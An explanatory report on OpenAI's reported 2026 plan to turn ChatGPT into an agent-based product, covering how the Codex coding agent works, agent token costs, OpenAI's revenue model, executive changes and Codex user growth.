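# OpenAI's "chat is dead" plan: turning ChatGPT from a chatbot into an agent for work

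## ChatGPT, agents and OpenAI's business before June 2026

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the San Francisco company OpenAI, which opened it to the public in late 2022. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to rebuild it around agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and quoted an unnamed senior employee as saying "Chat is dead". By then OpenAI had spent about eighteen months trying to get ChatGPT's users to adopt agents. Its first general-purpose agents lost most of their users or never had many. But Codex, an agent for programmers, was growing fast, and in spring 2026 OpenAI reorganised its product teams around it.

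### One task done two ways

A chatbot answers each message and then waits for the next one. OpenAI (2022) published sample conversations when it launched ChatGPT, and one of them shows the limits of this format. A programmer pastes in code that is not working. ChatGPT asks for more context, the programmer explains that an error never surfaces, and ChatGPT suggests adding a line to close a channel (a link through which parts of a program pass data). The pasted code already had such a line. ChatGPT could not run the program to test its suggestion, so the programmer had to do it.

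Chatbots and agents are both programs built around a model, the trained system that produces text. An agent takes a goal and works through a series of steps with tools, checking results as it goes, until it finishes the task or needs the user. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defined agents more loosely in a January 2025 launch video, saying that you give them a task "and they go off and do it" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Introducing Operator*, 2025).

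Take a small job: adding a diagram to a README, the page that introduces a software project. With a chatbot, the user pastes in the README, describes how the software fits together, gets back the text of a diagram, copies it into the file and looks at the page to see whether it came out right. If it didn't, the user types another message. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses the same job to explain how OpenAI's coding agent works:

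1. Codex assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. It holds the user's request, a list of tools (running commands, searching the web, updating a plan) and a description of the folder Codex is working in and what it may change there.
2. The model reads the prompt and, instead of answering, requests a tool call. In this case it asks to see the contents of the README.
3. Codex runs that command and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
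4. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses the next action, such as opening another file, writing the diagram or checking the edit.
5. Once the model stops requesting tools, it writes a closing message to the effect that the diagram is in place, and control returns to the user.

The middle steps can repeat hundreds of times before the user gets a reply. In Bolin's example, the user then says the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with everything so far still in the prompt.

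There is no sharp line between chatbots and agents. ChatGPT's models could search the web or run code during an ordinary conversation well before 2026, and The Decoder complained in *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* that OpenAI confused people by giving the word "agent" to a single product. Programs on this scale differ in how much they do between user messages and in who checks the work.

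### Why the loop costs more

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of one, and the usual measure of what a task costs to run. An agent uses many of them because the model has to process the whole history at every step. Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *a* more. Over *n* steps the model processes

*nP* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

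tokens. With a first prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 added per step, twenty steps come to 290,000 tokens, against roughly 5,000 for a single question and answer. Forty steps come to 980,000, so doubling the length of the job more than triples the total. (The numbers are illustrative, but the quadratic growth is the same growth that Bolin describes.) Developers soften this with caching, which reuses the computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed. Bolin writes that when caching works, the computing cost grows in line with the length of the job and not with its square. It lowers the bill without lowering the number of tokens processed, a distinction that *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cheaper coding agents, draws explicitly.

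Estimates of how many more tokens agents use than chat vary widely. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, four times each on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-message chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-answer reasoning problem. Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude models, had published much lower figures in June 2025, which Willison quoted. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as chat, and several agents working together used about 15 times as many. The two sources measured different things, since Bai and colleagues compared repairs to large code bases with a collection of coding chats, while Anthropic used its own usage data. Neither multiplier would apply to, say, an agent that fills in a spreadsheet.

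For a business, unpredictable costs may be a bigger problem than the average cost. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs at the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and up to thirty times as much in extreme cases. Accuracy tended to peak at moderate cost, and the expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The models' forecasts of their own token use were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, that nobody can price an agent well when its cost is known only after the work is done.

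### How OpenAI earned money from ChatGPT

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In July 2025 about 680 million people used it each week, and 35 million of them, or about one in twenty, were paying, according to figures that Stephanie Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi of The Information obtained. By May 2026 the weekly total had passed 900 million, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*.

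OpenAI had four main ways of making money from this. Individuals could subscribe, at prices from $8 a month for the Go plan (described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*) to $200 for the Pro plan. Companies bought accounts for their staff. Software developers paid by usage to call OpenAI's models from their own programs through an API. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also show advertisements to some ChatGPT users. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, defended the ads at Davos that month by saying the company's mission was to benefit everyone, not only those who can pay, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

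Business customers brought in a disproportionate share of OpenAI's revenue. By June 2026 there were about 2 million of them, and they accounted for roughly 40% of revenue, a share that could reach 50% by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Fortune (2026). When Friar explained ChatGPT's popularity in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), she emphasized homework, holiday plans, household budgets and health worries, all uses that people get for free or for a small monthly fee.

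Friar also published figures on revenue and computing capacity, which ITPro quoted in *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*. Annualised revenue, the yearly total implied by the current rate of sales, rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Computing capacity rose from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts over the same years. Friar took this to mean that more capacity would have brought in more customers. That may be right, but a company with rising sales can also afford more computing, so the figures don't show whether capacity increased revenue or revenue paid for capacity.

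Agents are awkward to price under this model because a subscriber's flat monthly fee doesn't rise with the cost of a long task, as a developer's usage-based payments do. OpenAI therefore has to set a usage allowance, which is the amount of agent work included in the subscription price.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent in 2025

OpenAI's first attempt at an agent for ordinary computer tasks was Operator, announced in *Introducing Operator* (2025) on January 23, 2025. It was a "research preview" open only to Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator used its own web browser. A model processed screenshots, then clicked, scrolled and typed as a person would, so websites did not have to build anything special for it. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and it was supposed to ask before placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI said at the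 time that Operator had trouble with slideshows and calendars.

In the launch demonstration, Altman and three colleagues asked Operator for a restaurant booking, tickets and groceries, then watched it work. Axios, in *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025), objected that people could already do all of these things easily without an agent, and that the time saved had to be weighed against the time spent supervising it.

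Six months later, on July 17, OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT. The new feature, described in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), combined Operator's browser with deep research, an existing tool that reads many web pages and writes a report. It ran on a virtual computer with a command line and could read from connected services such as Gmail. OpenAI's suggested uses had shifted toward office work, such as briefing the user on upcoming client meetings or studying three competitors and making a slide deck about them. On a benchmark of realistic spreadsheet edits, the agent scored 45.5% in OpenAI's own test, more than double the score of Microsoft's Copilot in Excel, but people scored 71.3%. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month and other paying users got 40.

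A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that ChatGPT agent peaked at about 4 million paying weekly users around its launch, or 11% of paying users, and fell below 1 million within a few months. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. The peak exceeded that share among subscribers, the only people with access, but was about 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users. Over the same period, OpenAI cut its forecast of 2025 revenue from selling agents by half, to $1.4 billion.

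The same source said people left because they did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder also cited slowness, unreliability and security problems. The limit of forty messages a month can't have helped, since it gave users little chance to form a habit. The episode is decent evidence that ChatGPT's users did not want just any agent, but weaker evidence about whether they would want one that was faster, more reliable and designed for a job they already had.

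### From "code red" to a single product team

In the first week of December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, which leaked to The Information and the Wall Street Journal. According to Fortune (2025), he called it a critical time for ChatGPT and said that OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising. The delay to advertising was short, given the January announcement. On December 9, Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, publicly described the push as an effort to improve the models faster in chosen areas. The December memo was about making the chatbot better, so The Next Web conflated two decisions when it later presented the code red as the start of OpenAI's turn to agents.

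OpenAI's change of direction became public in March 2026, in two Wall Street Journal reports. The first, on March 16, described a company-wide meeting the week before at which Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company must not be "distracted by side quests" and had to get productivity right, especially for businesses. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting, *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), there had been so many launches the year before that employees lost track of the strategy, and computing power was moved between teams at short notice. Simo called Anthropic's success with business customers and programmers a "wake-up call". OpenAI declined to comment.

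The second report, on March 19, disclosed OpenAI's plan for a desktop "superapp", one application that combines functions usually sold as separate apps. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, gives as models WeChat in China and Grab in Southeast Asia, which people use to chat, pay and shop. OpenAI planned something narrower, a single program for ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas web browser. This time the company confirmed the story the same day, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* (2026). The Journal had also obtained an internal note in which Simo wrote that OpenAI was spreading its efforts over too many apps. Simo then wrote on X that when a new bet starts to work, as Codex had, a company should double down on it. According to MacRumors, in *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex,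 and Atlas Browser*, Codex would first gain abilities beyond programming, ChatGPT and Atlas would then join it, and the mobile app would stay as it was.

Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, that the change AI had brought to programming would reach all office work within about six months. Alexander Embiricos, Codex's product lead, wanted to bring the Codex agent to ChatGPT's users without making them learn anything new or choose between modes.

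Heath's article appeared on April 3, the day Simo told staff about a medical leave. On April 17, three executives announced that they were leaving. Bill Peebles had led the video app Sora, which OpenAI had just decided to close. Kevin Weil had led OpenAI for Science, and Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI was dividing that group's work among its other teams, with its research tool Prism going to Codex. The third was Srinivas Narayanan, the technology chief for business applications. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) lists more exits over the summer: Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, in June, Simo in July and Lightcap in August. The departures of Peebles and Weil are clearly linked to the new strategy, since OpenAI had closed or broken up what they ran, but Lightcap said only that he wanted to start something new.

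In May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took permanent charge of product strategy and merged the teams behind ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API. Wired obtained another leaked memo describing the changes, and OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that Simo had worked on them. Sottiaux, the head of Codex, in effect took over ChatGPT as well. The Next Web reported that Sottiaux now led the core product for consumers, businesses and developers, while Nick Turley, who had overseen ChatGPT's growth, moved to products for large companies. One practical reason, Brockman had said on a podcast, was that OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for a personal assistant and Codex together.

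On June 3, The Information reported that OpenAI would combine Codex and ChatGPT within weeks. The Financial Times reported on the redesign a few days later.

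## What was reported in June 2026 and the reasons given

The Financial Times published its story on Sunday, June 7, 2026, under the headline "OpenAI plots biggest ChatGPT overhaul since launch". The paper cited more than a dozen current and former employees and described a plan to use the rebuilt ChatGPT to bring customers to products that earn OpenAI more, ahead of a possible initial public offering (IPO).

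According to the story and the people quoted in it, OpenAI had three reasons for the plan. Its staff believed that agents would be worth more to users than answers, that free users of the chatbot could become customers for higher-margin products, and that people would want one assistant for everything. Any of these could be true on its own, and in June 2026 the evidence was stronger for some than for others.

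### What would change, and what would not

A single unnamed senior OpenAI employee said "chat is dead." The technology writer M.G. Siegler, who quoted long passages of the story in *Chat is dead*, took the speaker to be someone who still worked at the company. Other outlets gave the phrase more authority. It-daily's *Plans ahead of IPO* attributes it to an executive, and the title of The Decoder's *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT* attributes it to the whole company. Two OpenAI managers spoke on the record: Thibault Sottiaux, by then in charge of the core product, and Alexander Embiricos, now head of enterprise product. Neither was as blunt in the remarks Siegler quoted.

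Reuters could not immediately verify the FT's story, and OpenAI did not immediately respond, according to Dey (2026) in *OpenAI plans ChatGPT 'superapp' overhaul ahead of listing, FT reports*. But OpenAI had already announced the general direction publicly, so anonymous employees were not the only source for it. OpenAI (2026) promised a superapp on March 31, when it announced a $122 billion funding round. About a week later, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser (2026), repeated the promise to business customers in *The next phase of enterprise AI*.

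Most of the new details concerned ChatGPT itself. The March plan had left the mobile app unchanged, but within weeks both the website and the mobile apps would gain prompts and features that pointed users to coding tools, image generation and services from partners such as Canva and Booking.com. OpenAI would later remove these additions, betting that its models could work out what a user wanted without them.

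In describing this last step, the Financial Times used "prompts" to mean suggestions on the screen. Its sentence about ditching "the prompts and features" comes straight after the one about adding them. The Decoder correctly called them nudges that would fade. For example, a user who wants a poster might at first see a button for making images, and in a later version just ask for the poster and get one. Several outlets misread "prompts" in its more usual sense, as the text that a user types. Gizmodo's *‘Chat Is Dead’* described OpenAI as doing away with typed requests, and iPhone in Canada's *Chat Is Dead* (2026) said it was dropping "manual prompts" entirely.

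The Financial Times did not report that OpenAI would remove chat. Siegler pointed this out the same day and contrasted chat with Sora, which OpenAI was closing. In *ChatGPT Is Dead?*, Top Architect nevertheless announced the end of the traditional chat window. OpenAI was still adding features to chat months later, including locked chats, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list on October 20.

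### Are agents worth more to users than answers?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI believed agents would be "a more valuable product than the chatbot". That could mean more valuable to users or to OpenAI. The article's examples, booking travel and organising calendars, suggest value to users. But they are similar to the errands in the Operator demonstration, and most subscribers who tried ChatGPT agent soon stopped using it.

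Dresser gave a better example, an agent that OpenAI's own sales team used. It researched companies inquiring about OpenAI's products, scored them against criteria, emailed the promising ones and updated the customer database. A chatbot could draft the email, but somebody would still have to do the rest. She wrote that the most advanced users had moved from getting help with tasks to managing teams of agents, though she was responsible for OpenAI's sales and had an obvious interest in saying so.

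Usage data from the same month allow a rough check. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT among individuals with free or personal paid accounts, organisational users with accounts through an employer, and OpenAI's own workers. It reports how many people in each group used Codex at least once in 28 days, and how much of the text generated across both products came from Codex.

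| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | almost all | 99.8% |

If under 1% of individuals produced 16.5% of the output through Codex, they generated an average of at least about twenty times as much there as the average individual did in ChatGPT. But tokens measure the volume of text, not its usefulness. An agent that writes and rewrites a file generates a lot of text that nobody reads, while a two-line answer about a medicine may be very valuable to the person who asked. The two products also overlap, since about 22% of ChatGPT exchanges involved a tool, such as web search, and about 40% of Codex exchanges did not.

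The gaps between the groups are more informative, since all three have access to similar models. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, plenty of informal training and colleagues who share what works. Johnston and colleagues reason that if adoption depended only on a model's capability, use would be similar wherever people had the same model. They conclude that adoption also depends on whether people have the right files, skills and ways of checking the work.

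By June there was some evidence to support the belief in agents for software and office jobs, though OpenAI employees and paid contractors wrote the study. Codex's weekly users had also grown more than fivefold since January. There was little evidence for the hundreds of millions of people on personal accounts. Earlier research cited by Johnston and colleagues found that nearly half of all prompts to the chatbot asked for information or advice, and programmers' use of an agent does not show whether those people have tasks to delegate. Dresser attributed low use to a "capability overhang", meaning that models can already do far more than people ask of them. That may be true, but a lack of demand would produce the same data.

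### Leading free users to paid products

The Financial Times described ChatGPT's new role as a route to products with higher margins. OpenAI had made a similar argument in March, calling its consumer audience a "front door" for business use. Someone gets used to ChatGPT at home, notices it can also build a spreadsheet or an app, and then either subscribes or uses it at work, where the employer pays. Dresser added that companies can more easily introduce a tool their employees already know.

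OpenAI had a reason to try, because few of its users paid. It had just over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one in eighteen of its more than 900 million weekly users. That share had risen only slightly from about one in twenty in July 2025, while the audience had grown by a third.

Codex looked different because most of its users were paying customers, as Dey relayed from the Financial Times. It had also passed 5 million weekly users. That was six times as many as when its desktop app came out in February, according to the OpenAI post quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Launches New Codex Tools For Non-Developers*. (Goria (2026), in *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*, mistakenly dated the growth from Codex's launch.) But people who go looking for a coding agent are likely to pay for one, while a student who follows a button from a homework question to Codex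 may not. To find out whether the new buttons lead more people to subscribe, OpenAI would have to show them to a random group of free users and compare how many later subscribed with how many did among free users who weren't shown them.

A subscriber on a flat monthly fee can also shrink OpenAI's margin, the revenue left after costs, by starting to delegate long tasks. Gizmodo described business customers who pay by the token as a clearer path to revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter* questioned whether coding, advertising and subscriptions together could cover the cost of OpenAI's infrastructure.

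OpenAI could also earn money from free users without selling them agents. In March it reported that its advertising pilot had reached more than $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. The company was taking in $2 billion a month at the time, so advertising was still only about 0.4% of its revenue.

On June 8, the day after the story, OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement for an IPO, and said it was announcing this because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly has a major ChatGPT overhaul in store* mentioned September as a possible date. September passed without an IPO, and in November Greg Brockman said the company could be ready in 2027.

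OpenAI's preparations to sell shares explain its hurry better than they explain the idea, because it first tried to make ChatGPT a hub for other services in March 2023, long before those preparations began. But the pressure to raise revenue lasted. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI wanted employees to put short-term revenue ahead of expanding its user base.

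### What the 50% target required

OpenAI expected the business share of its revenue to rise from about 40% to 50% by the end of the year. If revenue from everyone else stayed the same, business revenue would have to grow by about half to reach that share. For example, if total revenue were 100, with 40 from businesses and 60 from everyone else, business revenue would have to rise from 40 to 60.

If other revenue grows too, the target moves away. With other revenue growing by a fraction *g*, business revenue must reach 60(1 + *g*), so its required growth is

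1.5(1 + *g*) − 1.

| Change in other revenue | Business revenue needed | Required business growth | Resulting growth in total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 54 | 35% | 8% |
| 0% | 60 | 50% | 20% |
| +20% | 72 | 80% | 44% |
| +50% | 90 | 125% | 80% |

At the March rate of $2 billion a month, business customers were bringing in roughly $800 million. To match other revenue, they would have to bring in $1.2 billion a month if that revenue stayed flat, or $1.44 billion if it grew by 20%. Business revenue would therefore have to grow by 50% or 80%, which is about 6% or 9% a month between early June and the end of December.

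The target was also older than the June coverage suggested. OpenAI had written on March 31 that business customers supplied "more than 40%" of revenue and were on track to match consumers by the end of 2026. If the share was still about 40% in June, business and consumer revenue had grown at similar rates since March, and OpenAI had less time to close the same gap. However, the Financial Times may have used the older figure. Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026) reported that Brockman said in November that businesses supplied more than half of revenue.

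The share of revenue that comes from businesses is a poor measure of a move from chat to agents. A law firm that buys ordinary ChatGPT accounts for its staff adds to the 40% even if they only ask questions, while a freelance programmer who pays for a personal plan to use Codex adds to the other 60%. OpenAI could also have reached its target with no growth in business revenue if consumer revenue had fallen by a third.

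iPhone in Canada blurred this by writing that a lot of the 40% came from Codex. Neither OpenAI's March announcement nor Dresser's note supports that. Both give the 40% for business customers as a whole and then list Codex separately, by number of users and with no revenue figure.

### One assistant for everything

Sottiaux told the Financial Times that OpenAI was building "your own personal agent", which would help with private life and work. People would reach it from a phone, a computer or the web, or talk to it in the car. Embiricos said he didn't think there would be "a large number of distinct brands" once artificial general intelligence exists (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). He expected there would probably be one entity he could ask for anything.

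These predictions come from people building the product, and Embiricos's depends on a technology for which he gave no arrival date. In March, OpenAI had made a claim about current users, writing that they "do not want disconnected tools", but gave no data for it. Dresser had spoken with hundreds of customers, and she reported that companies were tired of AI products that did not work with each other. But a company could fix that problem by connecting several assistants properly. Her own plan for businesses consisted of Frontier, a system for managing all of a company's agents, and the superapp for its employees.

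The best evidence for a single assistant came from inside OpenAI, where Codex had almost entirely replaced ChatGPT for work. Employees settled on one tool once it could do most of what they needed. But they chose the specialised one, and they may not be typical users because they work for the company that makes both.

It is also unclear whether people want the same assistant at home and at work. Siegler compared this to when employees began bringing their own phones to the office and companies had to adapt. A personal assistant already tailored to someone's habits might spread the same way. But employers have good reasons to keep an agent that can open company files separate from one that reads an employee's private email. Siegler acknowledged that the opposite of OpenAI's prediction might be true.

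### First reactions

Siegler worried most about the brand. ChatGPT had become to AI what Kleenex is to tissues, and a shift toward business software could leave people unsure what it was for. He wondered whether OpenAI would keep the name. He also thought it would be "wild" to give up ground in chatbots just as Google was catching up. Google had announced in May that its Gemini app had 900 million monthly users. This objection is hard to dismiss, because OpenAI's plan to find paying customers among its free users works only if free users keep coming. Siegler also noticed a smaller concern for partner companies, which was that OpenAI meant to remove the buttons leading to their services later.

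Gizmodo was wary because OpenAI had made similar promises before. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Plugins, add-ons from other companies that Gizmodo called promising but half-baked. OpenAI later withdrew them. It tried again with apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025, and hints of a superapp date from about the same time. The models of 2026 could do much more than those of 2023, so the early failure is weak evidence about the new plan. It does suggest that people won't necessarily use other services just because they can reach them through ChatGPT. Gizmodo advised OpenAI to concentrate on an interface that would get existing ChatGPT users to use the coding and agent tools.

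Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, gave the Financial Times a less flattering explanation for the change. A year earlier, she said, OpenAI's strategy had been to "swing for the fences" while Anthropic's was to make money first. Now both wanted to go public, and "investors care more about money than dreams". Her account fits Fidji Simo's "wake-up call" remark in March.

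If OpenAI and Anthropic are converging, OpenAI's large consumer audience is one of the main things that still sets it apart. Forlini (2026) suggested in October, in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, that this consumer business and accelerating revenue might give OpenAI a better financial story than Anthropic.

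## Codex, the coding agent the plan was built on

Codex was the only OpenAI agent whose user base was growing fast when the company decided to rebuild ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that an agent good at programming could also do office work, and that other people would take to it as programmers had. The first claim follows fairly directly from how Codex works, but the second is a prediction, and the evidence for it comes mostly from programmers, early adopters and OpenAI's own staff.

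### From a bug report to a finished change

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that holds the code and a history of every change to it. Suppose an online shop charges postage twice whenever a customer changes address at checkout. The shop's developer opens the repository in Codex and describes the problem. Codex then runs the loop that Bolin described, roughly like this:

1. It searches the repository for the code that calculates postage and reads the relevant files, along with any standing instructions the team has left for agents.
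2. If the job has several parts, it writes a short plan and updates it along the way.
3. It edits the files. Here it might find two places that add the charge and remove one of them.
4. It runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. If a test fails, the error message goes into the prompt and Codex tries again. It may also write a new test that changes the address and expects a single charge.
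5. It shows the developer a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files. She can accept the changes, ask for different ones or throw them away.

ChatGPT could not take the fourth step in 2022, when it suggested a line that the programmer's code already contained. Codex can find a mistake like that before a person sees it. But tests catch only what somebody thought to check, so a person still has to review the diff, and faster agents produce more diffs. By February 2026, code review had become "the next bottleneck for coding agents", according to a chapter heading in Every's *Transcript* of an interview with Sottiaux and his colleague Andrew Ambrosino.

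Codex can do all this on the developer's own computer or on one of OpenAI's. An agent that runs commands on someone's computer could delete the wrong files or send private ones elsewhere, so the local version works inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. According to an analysis Willison published in 2025, the sandbox let Codex write only to folders the user had approved and blocked outgoing network access by default.

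In the cloud, Codex works in a separate environment. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, the 2025 version could work for up to 30 minutes from a simple task description and return a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the shared code. Using the cloud version is closer to handing work to a colleague, since the developer can do something else in the meantime. The local version is more useful when a job depends on files and programs that exist only on the user's computer.

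### Why a coding agent can make a spreadsheet

Modern Excel, Word and PowerPoint files are compressed bundles of structured text, and a program can open, change or create them without using the Office apps. An agent that writes and runs programs can therefore make all three types of file.

OpenAI suggests using its agents for tasks such as calculating a month-end budget variance, the gap between what each department planned to spend and what it spent. Codex can write a short program that opens both sets of figures, matches the departments, subtracts one column from the other and saves a new workbook with a chart. The program does the arithmetic and the model reads only the result, even if the accounts run to 40,000 rows. This uses fewer tokens and avoids mistakes in long sums. The user may never look at the code. Web pages are simpler for Codex to produce because they are already made of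 code.

Users can also save a procedure as a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that Codex follows whenever a certain kind of task comes up. A finance team could write down its month-end routine once and reuse it. Johnston and colleagues found that 5.4% of weekly Codex users were using skills at the start of March 2026 and 26.6% by June 11.

But office work often has no equivalent of software tests. Johnston and colleagues think software came first because it is digital, splits into many separate pieces and produces results that people can verify. A program can check that the columns of a budget add up, but not whether the sales forecast behind them is realistic. Someone who knows the business has to judge that, and checking a long report may take much of the time Codex saved by writing it.

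Non-technical staff at OpenAI also used Codex for technical work they would once have passed to an engineer. Engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the work that people in business functions did with it, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

### Growth from January to September 2026

OpenAI released the first version of Codex in April 2025 as a command-line program, which users operate by typing text. It gained users slowly at first. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) attributes this to poor Windows support, little investment from OpenAI and a model that developers thought was weaker than Anthropic's on large projects.

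In February 2026 OpenAI released a stronger model and a desktop app that lets a user supervise several agents at once. It also ran a Super Bowl commercial for Codex, which Sottiaux told Every was "quite surprising". By March 4 OpenAI was presenting Codex as a gateway to agents for business, according to *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026).

An April update called "Codex for (almost) everything" extended Codex well beyond programming. It added support for much longer prompts and for computer use, Operator's method of reading the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI described this as building its superapp in the open. This fits the plan reported in March, under which Codex would gain abilities beyond programming before it was combined with ChatGPT. Codex had 4 million weekly users by the middle of that month, according to NeuronFeed (2026), which cited the Wall Street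 Journal.

In July OpenAI began reporting a combined total for Codex and ChatGPT Work, the office agent it launched on July 9, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). It is unclear what the August figure covers. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) cites a post in which Sottiaux gave it for Codex, but also internal data obtained by CNBC that showed about the same number for OpenAI's coding and work agents together. The latest figure comes from OpenAI's developer conference in late September, which 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) covered.

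| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 600,000 | Codex | 虎嗅网 |
| February | more than 1 million | Codex | Every |
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex | Kahn |
| Early April | 3 million | Codex | NeuronFeed |
| Mid-April | 4 million | Codex | NeuronFeed |
| June 2 | more than 5 million | Codex | OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) |
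| July 9 | more than 5 million | Codex | OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) |
| July 21 | more than 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | The Next Web |
| Late August | 20 million | unclear | 虎嗅网 |
| Late September | more than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 新浪网 |

Growth was fast on any of the available figures, but the January figure of 600,000 may be a little low. A rise from 600,000 to 5 million would be more than eightfold, while Johnston and colleagues wrote only that weekly users grew "more than fivefold" between January 1 and June 1. OpenAI says the number has grown more than sixfold since the desktop app came out, which implies at most about 800,000 users in early February.

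Growth was also uneven. Codex added a million weekly users in two weeks in April, then took about seven weeks to add the next million. On July 9 OpenAI was still writing "more than 5 million". The company may not have updated the number, but by the published figures, growth had slowed well before Codex became part of ChatGPT.

The total then doubled in twelve days, but over the same period OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-5.6, merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and begun counting users of a second product. When the total reached 6 million, OpenAI also reset everyone's usage allowance and temporarily lifted the five-hour limits on its Plus, Business and Pro plans, with further resets at 7 and 8 million, according to 凤凰网科技's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). The article likened the resets to a sales promotion and criticized OpenAI for not explaining what a person had to do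 to count as active. The published totals don't show how much of the jump came from each change, or how many of the 35 million use Codex.

### What OpenAI launched on June 2

OpenAI held an event called "Intelligence at Work" on June 2, five days before the Financial Times story. The company announced there that it would bring Codex into ChatGPT and introduced several features for people who don't program.

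The main ones were six plugins, each for a different kind of job: data analytics, creative production, sales, product design, public equity investing and investment banking. Each plugin connected Codex to outside services and came with skills for the job, for a total of 62 apps and 110 skills, according to OpenAI's *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026). With the sales plugin, for example, Codex could look up a customer in Salesforce, prepare notes for a meeting and update the customer's record afterwards. The "sales" label at least gives a salesperson a place to start, which the general-purpose ChatGPT agent did not.

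Another feature, Annotations, lets users mark part of a document, spreadsheet or slide and have Codex work on that part alone. It extends a tool that let developers highlight part of an app's interface and type how it should change (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A user can ask for a clearer label on a chart, or ask where a claim in an investment memo came from. This makes reviewing easier, though the user still has to notice what is wrong. OpenAI also previewed Sites, which lets Codex publish a dashboard or small web app that colleagues open through a link.

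Non-developers made up about 20% of Codex's users at the time, OpenAI reported, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Most new users could still have been developers. If developers grow by a fraction *r* and non-developers by 3*r*, then for every 100 existing users the newcomers are

80*r* developers and 20 × 3*r* = 60*r* non-developers,

so about 43% of newcomers are non-developers. They become the majority of newcomers only when they grow more than four times as fast.

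According to figures published on June 25, the number of non-developers with individual accounts had grown 137-fold since August 2025, and the number with organisational accounts 189-fold. The starting numbers must have been tiny. OpenAI had roughly a million non-developers on Codex in June, so even if all of them had individual accounts, that group would have started with only about 7,000 people.

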